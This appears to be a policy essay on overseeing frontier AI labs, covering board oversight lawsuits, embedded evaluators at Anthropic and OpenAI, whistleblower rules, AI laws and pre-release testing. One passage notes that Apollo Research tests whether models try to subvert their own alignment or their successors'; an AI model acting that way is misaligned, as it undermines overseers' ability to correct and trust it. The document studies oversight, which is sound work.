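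Shareholders can also sue directors who never set up a way to hear about serious dangers. These suits rely on the duty of oversight from the *Caremark* case, and they seldom succeeded before 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people, and the company's board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

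An AI lab whose board had no procedure for hearing about dangerous test results would be in a similar position to Blue Bell. But a board that sets up a committee and listens to it is fairly safe in court, even if it makes a bad decision. Food and aircraft makers also work under detailed safety law, which made it easier to argue that their directors had neglected a legal duty and not just a business risk. New AI laws could strengthen this kind of lawsuit, because once a law requires a lab to follow its own safety framework, ignoring the framework is a violation that directors have to watch for.

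### Evaluators inside the lab

Directors and the public mostly learn about a model from the company that built it. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on whether a company monitors all its systems and how it responds to warnings, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

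In September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same. The arrangements that followed differ a lot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, with six people | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records of past runs |
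| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | Own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Predefined categories | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay it for this work, and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic may redact material such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of how its models are built. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself decides what falls into these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)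 says the company wants public accountability but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors.

OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its task is to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the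 relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. This may matter more than any of the restrictions, because it gives the committee's part-time members a second source of evidence. They have otherwise relied on the company's own tests.

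METR's first results show both the value of access and the effect of redaction. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research explained most of the acceleration. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

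According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These terms were still better than those Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it made no redactions to it.

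A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but argued that the missing material could speed up other developers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that Anthropic could share the material with a committee able to keep it secret and still protect it from competitors. His proposal seems reasonable, provided the committee can protect the document.

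Critics also doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at the labs (which METR itself disclosed), and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR can also only report what it finds, though Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a lab could later sign a contract giving an outsider the authority to stop its work. A smaller step would be to require the board to respond in writing to an evaluator's serious findings before a release.

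### Employees who report risks

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. People familiar with OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, revealed that it was short of computing power. But employees who speak up can lose their jobs and sometimes their shares. OpenAI had exit agreements that let it cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticized the company, and it dropped them in 2024 after Vox reported on them.

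Since January 2026, California has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious AI risks. A lab may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large labs must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and update directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly updates are much too slow if the lab plans to release a dangerous model in ten days. An employee worried about a poorly understood risk may also struggle to show that the danger is "specific".

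On October 9, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP reported that an internal investigation had found they broke rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

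Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten everyone else who has a concern. California's law might not have protected a conversation with METR anyway, since METR is neither a public authority nor an employee's manager. About five weeks later, OpenAI gave Apollo's assessors a list of approved employees. NPR reports that the assessors can ask to add people, but if anyone not on the list contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem without OpenAI's knowledge therefore can't safely go to the assessors. Legislators could fix this by protecting employees who report problems to embedded evaluators.

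### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act turn some of the labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. The European code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
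| Governance | Publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework, under a new state office | Name who is responsible for serious risks, and report on the model to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
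| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more |

These laws make it harder for a lab to quietly ignore its own policy. But the American ones leave most of the policy's content to the lab, so a company can comply with SB 53 by faithfully following a weak framework. If it drops a promise to pause, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. None of the laws requires a lab to give a particular person or committee the power to halt.

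The European Commission can go further and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but that power does little about systems a lab uses only for its own work. Mehta (2026) finds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that these internal systems remain largely outside any formal regime, even though labs often use their most capable models internally first. California's required summaries of internal risks help a little, but the labs write the summaries themselves.

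### Testing before release

The US government has more influence over model releases than its laws suggest. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in *Lawfare*, argues that this is licensing in practice.

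The government has shown that it can stop a release, which no outside evaluator can do. But an applicant for an ordinary licence knows from published standards what it has to prove, and it can appeal the decision. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its framework. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they were in a dispute with the company, as the Pentagon already was with Anthropic.

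Britain relies on labs to cooperate with testing. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary question and the government's answer, states that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release. But a lab can decline, as Anthropic did with its latest model in September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

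### One rule for every lab

Courts and evaluators act on one lab at a time, so a lab that becomes more careful may lose business to the others. Suppose two labs each expect to earn $50 billion. Delaying a new model by three months would cost a lab $3 billion in sales but save it $5 billion in expected losses from accidents. If only one lab delays, it also loses customers worth $10 billion to its rival.

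| | The rival releases now | The rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| The lab releases now | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| The lab delays | $42 billion | $52 billion |

Suppose each of two rival labs earns $8 billion more by releasing immediately than by delaying, whatever the other does. Both then release immediately and earn $50 billion each, although they would earn $52 billion each if both delayed. A lab that delays earns $10 billion less if its rival releases than if its rival also delays, and a rule that makes both wait removes that risk. Selfish labs could therefore support the rule even though neither would delay alone, and this is true even before counting any harm to outsiders.

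The rule needs enforcement, because a lab that breaks it while its rival complies still gains $8 billion. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $16 billion to deter them. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Europe's would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's current annual sales rate of $68 billion. The power to block the release would work better than either fine.

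People inside the labs have asked for common rules. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman and Musk agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

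In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait addresses a danger that release rules don't cover, because a lab can use a model for research without ever selling it. Inspectors would need to see the lab's computing records to enforce the wait, so the proposal depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

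*Axios* reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that big companies ask for rules that only they can afford. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's sales but half the sales of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 already reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

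Sacks's objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply first to the labs with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. It is stronger if officials decide case by case which training is too risky, because established labs have lawyers and government contacts that a new competitor lacks. A rule isn't bad just because a company would benefit from it, but that benefit is a good reason for someone else to write the details.

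### The limits of governments

Common rules bind only the labs within a government's reach. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. They point out that rivals have accepted inspections before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a data center is being used to train.

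Legislation is also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 19 months before it takes effect. If developers release a major model every 110 days, they will release about five in that time. A legislature can impose a general duty and let an agency update the technical standards, but the agency then needs experts whom the labs also want to hire.

The flow of experts between labs and governments creates conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether voluntary commitments are still enough after the Hugging Face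 incident. Independent evaluators could supply some of the expertise governments lack if governments paid them and guaranteed their access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal for such support by December 15, but governments shouldn't let a lab design its own supervision.

Governments may also want AI to advance quickly. They buy it for their armed forces, hope it will raise growth and tax revenue, and fear falling behind other countries. The Defense Department, for example, pressed Anthropic to lift safety limits. The United States had a similar conflict of interest in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. Congress could similarly keep decisions about dangerous AI models away from the departments that want to use them.
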